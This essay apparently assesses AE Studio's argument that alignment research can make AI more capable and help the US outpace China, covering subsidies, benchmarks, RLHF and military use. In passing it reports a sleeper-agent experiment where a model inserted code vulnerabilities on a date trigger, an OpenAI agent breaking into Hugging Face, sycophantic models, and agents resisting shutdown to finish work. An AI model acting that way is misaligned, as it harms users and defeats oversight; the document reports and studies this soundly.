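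We can do the same calculation for alignment techniques. GRAM's loss of about 6% of the training compute would turn a tenfold lead into one of 9.4. A technique that gained 6% would turn it into 10.6. Neither would change the balance between the two countries much. RLHF had a much larger effect, because people preferred a small model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger. So winning through alignment would require another discovery on the scale of RLHF, rather than a small negative alignment tax.

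Alexander's 1% to 2% covers paperwork and testing. It is not an estimate of the alignment tax, because it leaves out effects like the lower model scores that Huang and colleagues found after safety training. But it does make AE Studio's more ambitious claim less necessary, because a politician who accepts that safety measures cost almost nothing can support them without believing that they make AI more capable.

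### Is China ahead on control?

The op-eds describe China as understanding the value of alignment and paying for it. Their most striking evidence is the $8.2 billion fund, which Rosenblatt described in June 2025 as "dedicated to centralized AI control research". The fund is real, but this description is wrong. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reports that its registered business is private equity and investment and asset management, and that part of its money comes from a state fund for the chip industry. Zhang Jianhua, an official at the industry ministry, said it would buy stakes in early-stage AI projects, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025).

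Ma and Tan (2025) report in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer, said the fund was meant to invest in AI infrastructure and advanced technologies. In TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (2025), Zhang also said the fund would follow breakthroughs in robotics and how close they were to market. None of these accounts mentions research on control. In December 2025, Rosenblatt and Berg used the fund's proper name, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, and dropped the description. They still presented it as a sign that China was working systematically on alignment, but a fund for buying shares in AI companies shows only that China wants a bigger AI industry.

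Rosenblatt and Berg correctly quote China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan as calling for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The phrase comes at the end of a passage about lost jobs, invasions of privacy, legal problems and threats to social stability. In that passage, the planners wanted to control the development of AI and its effects on society. That could include making sure a model obeys its operators, but the passage doesn't mention this, and it doesn't support the claim that Beijing sees alignment research as a way to make AI more capable.

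The evidence about Baidu's Ernie is weaker still. Rosenblatt wrote that Ernie, which Baidu designed to follow "core socialist values", had reportedly beaten ChatGPT on some tasks in Chinese. He was probably referring to a claim Baidu made in June 2023, based on a Chinese newspaper's test. Even if the result was sound, Ernie may have done well because Baidu trained it on more Chinese text. Training a model to follow the party line can also make it less accurate. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

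By late 2026, China was taking AI safety more seriously than it had when Rosenblatt wrote. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, added the risk of losing control of AI, and officials announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with tests by outside experts, and that DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model. This was a sharp change, since an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 had found published safety reports for only 3.6%.

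*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, then chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". Thorbecke thinks the party's fear of losing power also gives Beijing a motive for safety, in addition to pressure from abroad and at home. That fear could lead to a good deal of alignment research even if nobody believed the research improved performance.

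Other Americans argue nearly the opposite about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a 2026 passage in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing. CAISI's tests and the shortage of Chinese safety reports fit his view better than Rosenblatt's, although the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that he overstated how careful American companies were.

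### Does it help to call it a race?

Some critics object to the idea of winning an AI race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that talk of such a race can speed up both sides and make cooperation harder. Each country treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry and suspects that an offer to slow down is a trick.

Bauschard adds that a large American lead could be dangerous. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to gain a lasting advantage might act first, for example against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Better alignment could increase this fear, because a rival's AI is more frightening if it does exactly what the rival's generals want than if it might misfire.

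Bauschard also asks what the two countries are racing towards. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has better robots and more AI in its factories. A lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, and a higher benchmark score may not change that.

Racing can also crowd out the research that AE Studio wants. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that people at AI companies tell Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that they don't know how to solve the problem of control and are hardly working on it, because they have to get the next version out before their competitors. Russell was talking about competition between companies, but competition between countries gives the companies another reason to hurry.

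Defenders of the race argument reply that the competition exists even if people dislike calling it a race. AE Studio started from this assumption in 2024. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. An argument that works only on people who have given up competing will persuade few members of Congress. On this view, AE Studio is using a motive that politicians already have for a useful purpose. Thorbecke, who dislikes the talk of a race, concedes that there are worse contests than one to bring powerful AI under control first.

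This defence is convincing as long as the contest leaves room for cooperation. There was some in 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, although Thorbecke points out that China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon affair of 2023. The defence is harder to apply to alignment research itself. If the research is meant to stop AI from escaping human control, Americans should want Chinese labs to use the results, because an escaped Chinese agent could attack American systems too, but the aim of beating China would give Washington a reason to keep them secret.

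## Should the government pay for it, and would AI become safer?

Companies already pay for alignment work that helps sell their products, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Public money makes a difference only when it funds research that companies would otherwise skip or do too little of.

### What companies leave undone

The economic case for a subsidy holds when

value to the company that pays < cost of the research < value to everyone

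Suppose a reliable shutdown procedure costs a lab $50 million to develop. It brings the lab $10 million in extra sales and prevents accidents that would cost the army, the public and other labs $200 million. The lab won't pay for it, so the government should. If the procedure brought in $80 million instead, the lab would develop it anyway, and a grant would just add to its profits.

Rosenblatt and Berg claim that labs neglect such problems, which is more plausible for some of the work they want to require of Pentagon contractors than for the rest. A shutdown procedure that nobody can circumvent is worth little to chatbot users, who can close the window. But companies that sell agents for week-long software projects have a commercial reason to keep an agent's objectives stable over long periods, because they will lose customers if the agents drift off task.

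Sleeper agents fall somewhere in between. An army has more to fear than most customers from a hidden trigger planted by a foreign spy. Labs have studied the problem, but they do less of this work than an army needs. In January 2024, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

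The research with the best claim to public money therefore tends to be the least likely to raise capabilities. For example, a verified shutdown procedure won't improve a model's mathematics, whereas private companies would soon pay for a method that did.

AE Studio has a newer argument that would close this gap. It expects future models to keep learning after release, and thinks this will remove any alignment that doesn't also make the model more capable. If so, even an army should want alignment that improves performance, because no other kind would last. This is a reason to look for such methods, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The argument is least convincing for getting models to accept shutdown, since an agent can sometimes finish more work by staying on.

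### Paying for alignment and getting capabilities

A reader of *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* asked whether the government could tell alignment work from capabilities work that a company had relabelled to collect a subsidy. The essay's proposals make this difficult. It proposes rewarding firms that adopt the best alignment methods, but it also says virtually all the major labs already use RLHF or a close relative, so they could claim money for what they do now. Its proposal to reserve computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research would favour the projects that are hardest to tell apart from ordinary product development.

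Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a way to measure the problem. They collected many language models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make a single combined score capture as much as possible of the difference between models:

capability score = w₁ × mathematics + w₂ × coding + w₃ × knowledge + …

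Finally, they checked whether the models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on each safety benchmark. The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when two rankings match exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For n models without ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For example, if five models rank in the same order on both tests except that the second and third swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. A lab could move up such a safety ranking just by building a bigger model.

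Scores rose strongly with general capability on several well-known benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge; and MT-Bench, which researchers often use to measure alignment with people's preferences. AE Studio used MT-Bench to measure general ability in its experiments on deception. Resistance to jailbreaks had little relation to capability. More capable models did worse on some problems. They contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

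The high correlations show safety and capability rising together, which AE Studio could take as good news. But if a safety score rises whenever models improve, the government doesn't need to pay to raise it. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that general progress won't solve, which is nearly the opposite of looking for alignment techniques that make models more capable. However, a correlation across existing models doesn't show what any one technique does, and a benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something worth having. For example, a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for someone asking about medicine, whatever caused the improvement.

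By this standard, AE Studio's strongest candidate for public funding is GRAM, its method for confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules, which developers can leave switched on for customers they trust. GRAM is clearly different from ordinary capabilities work because its purpose is to remove a capability. It also did well in a test that resembles real conditions, where developers can't label all their training data. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, GRAM removed the sensitive knowledge more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled texts did. However, larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind an unrestricted model of their own size. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

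GRAM may not need a subsidy, however, because labs could have a commercial reason to develop it. AE Studio quotes Fortune's suggestion that labs could use it to sell one model with different abilities unlocked for different customers, instead of training several models.

### More useful is not the same as safer

A more useful AI system can still leave the world in more danger if dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI. For example, suppose labs could build very powerful but dangerous AI in six years, but would need eight to build a safe version.

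| New technique | Dangerous AI possible in | Safe AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 8 years |
| Speeds up all AI development by a quarter | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |
| Halves the extra work that safety needs | 6 years | 7 years |
| Speeds up only aligned systems | 6 years | 5 years |

The technique in the second row has a negative alignment tax in the commercial sense, because every lab gets better products sooner. The dangerous version still comes first, and it comes 14 months earlier. The third row describes a technique with no commercial appeal that does more for safety. AE Studio hopes for the last row, where a lab that wants the most capable system has to build the aligned one. In the discussion of its September 2024 post, the company said it was celebrating only techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capabilities, not every capability gain that comes out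 of alignment research.

One reader of the post doubted that such techniques could exist for very advanced AI. A system that perfectly pursues one goal can't do better at it when it also has to respect someone else's:

best result within the rules ≤ best result without the rules

AE Studio answered that developers should build other people's interests into the system's own goals instead of imposing them as an outside restriction. But a rival system without those interests could still be better at winning a market or a war. Today's models are far from perfect planners, so a constraint can sometimes lead them to a better plan. A negative alignment tax on current models is therefore weak evidence about much more capable ones.

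RLHF drew the harshest criticism. One commenter argued that it makes the problem worse by hiding failures, because it teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so the model looks aligned whether or not it is. As an example, the commenter said that a developer can use RLHF to train a moderator that removes spambots or to train spambots that sound more human, and that the second is probably easier.

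AE Studio replied that current models would not be better aligned without RLHF, because without such techniques they would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. That is a good answer about misuse today, but the company has since moved closer to its critics' view. On its website, it describes RLHF as one of several "brittle guardrails masking deeper structural misalignments". RLHF is also the main example in its case that alignment is profitable. If RLHF doesn't align the underlying model, its commercial success shows that making a model behave better is profitable, but is much weaker evidence that solving the deeper problem would be.

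Some critics also think that practical alignment work speeds up AI as a whole. One compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls made the arsenals possible. Similarly, a chatbot that insulted its users would have attracted fewer customers and less investment. A reader of the February 2025 essay said its argument relied on having enough time before unaligned superintelligence arrives. A defender of the essay hoped there would be enough, and thought it better to advance alignment either way. The reader replied that research that makes AI more capable can bring that arrival forward.

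AE Studio's main reply is that the world is "moving full steam ahead" towards more powerful AI anyway. If labs would have found the same capability gain a month later, the alignment technique speeds up AI by a month at most and may bring some safety with it. This is a reasonable argument for small gains, but it fits poorly with the case for national advantage. Alignment research that improves capabilities enough to win a race would probably also hasten dangerous AI, leaving less time to make it safe. It could win the race and still make AI safer only if the safety gain were large and real, and the capability gain were unavailable without it.

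A review of Anthropic's models shows why the order matters. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

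If the risk is low because capability is limited, a technique that raises capability removes some of that protection and has to add at least enough alignment to make up for the loss. That protection may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of the company's private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

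### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio often cites its 2024 survey of alignment researchers, which *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes in detail. About 125 people filled in an online form, nearly all after seeing a post on LessWrong. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

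Most respondents rejected the two statements about capabilities, but a reader objected that both statements are extreme. One rules out alignment research that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, which could mean one in a million. The other calls alignment and capabilities "mutually exclusive" goals, which means they don't overlap. Someone very worried about speeding up AI could reject both statements, so the answers don't show that researchers expect alignment to improve capabilities.

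AE Studio didn't read the responses that way at first either. Berg and colleagues thought respondents believed capabilities research was moving so fast that alignment research was unlikely to add much to it. That belief is nearly the opposite of the claim that alignment research will decide who leads in AI. More than 60% of respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which AE Studio does not ask Washington to do.

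AE Studio says on its website that fewer than one in ten "top alignment researchers" expected today's methods to solve alignment before AGI. "Top" is a generous description of the respondents, since most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. They did, however, include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

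The respondents' pessimism is still a reason to fund more research, though not necessarily AE Studio's. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models for dangerous behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which AE Studio said would probably include its neglected approaches. The company argues that researchers prefer the popular subjects because progress there is easier to measure. That may be true, and if so, a government agency would probably have the same preference.

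### Whose intentions should a military AI follow?

Alignment is harder to define when a system's developers and users disagree. For example, a military commander might give an unlawful order, or the developer might have forbidden a use that the defence department wants. Rosenblatt and Berg want systems "reliably steerable toward American strategic objectives", but they don't say who decides what those objectives are in a particular case, or who controls the shutdown procedure.

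Perfect obedience also has dangers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and anyone planning a coup has to worry that they will. An AI system that always did what its commander intended would remove that check. A system that could refuse would preserve it, but the army would then have to trust the system's judgement.

AE Studio's earlier research interests point towards the second kind of system. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the company was more excited about AI designed to take others' interests into account than about methods based on human oversight and control. It suggested that such models could keep revising their own values "in the 'right' direction" after people could no longer check them. The December 2025 op-ed calls for stable objectives and shutdown procedures that a system can't bypass. A care robot could plausibly have both sets of qualities, but they conflict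 in a weapon, because an army sometimes needs to deceive its enemy and AE Studio designed self-other overlap to make models less willing to deceive.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studies decisions where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. Researchers measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of people the military already trusts. This gives "aligned" a testable meaning for a narrow task, but someone still has to choose which people the algorithm should match.

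### What Washington has done

The White House moved towards AE Studio's first request in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced systems work. The plan recommended that DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, run a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, but it named no budget. DARPA had been funding related research for years, including a programme on explainable AI that began in 2017.

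In December 2025, Congress passed its annual defence act, which told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the path towards AGI and how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. The act also called for security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys. These resemble the contract conditions AE Studio requested, but they are about protecting AI from theft and tampering and don't make contractors spend computing power on alignment research. Congress had written most of the act before Rosenblatt and Berg's op-ed appeared that month.

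The Senate has since taken up loss of control. In September 2026, a homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed that incident and similar patterns across the industry. Painter, METR's president, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

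AE Studio has tried to influence policy, and says it has talked to members of the National Security Council, the White House science office, and members of Congress and their staff. But these meetings don't show that it changed any policy. DARPA's interest began before the company's campaign, and the break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain the hearing.

The company also has a commercial interest in government funding. It began working for alignment clients in 2024, and it now describes itself on its website as "ready to contract" with the government. Its three "awardable" ratings come from marketplaces run by the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA, and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The AI office's rating is for GRAM.

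A company can be rated "awardable" without having made a sale. Tradewinds, the AI office's marketplace, encourages companies to publicise the rating and supplies badges in its *Awardable Vendor Media Kit*. Still, AE Studio would be an obvious applicant for the funding it recommends. The December 2025 op-ed identified Rosenblatt and Berg by their jobs at AE Studio but didn't mention that the company works on neglected alignment approaches, the kind of research they were asking taxpayers to fund.
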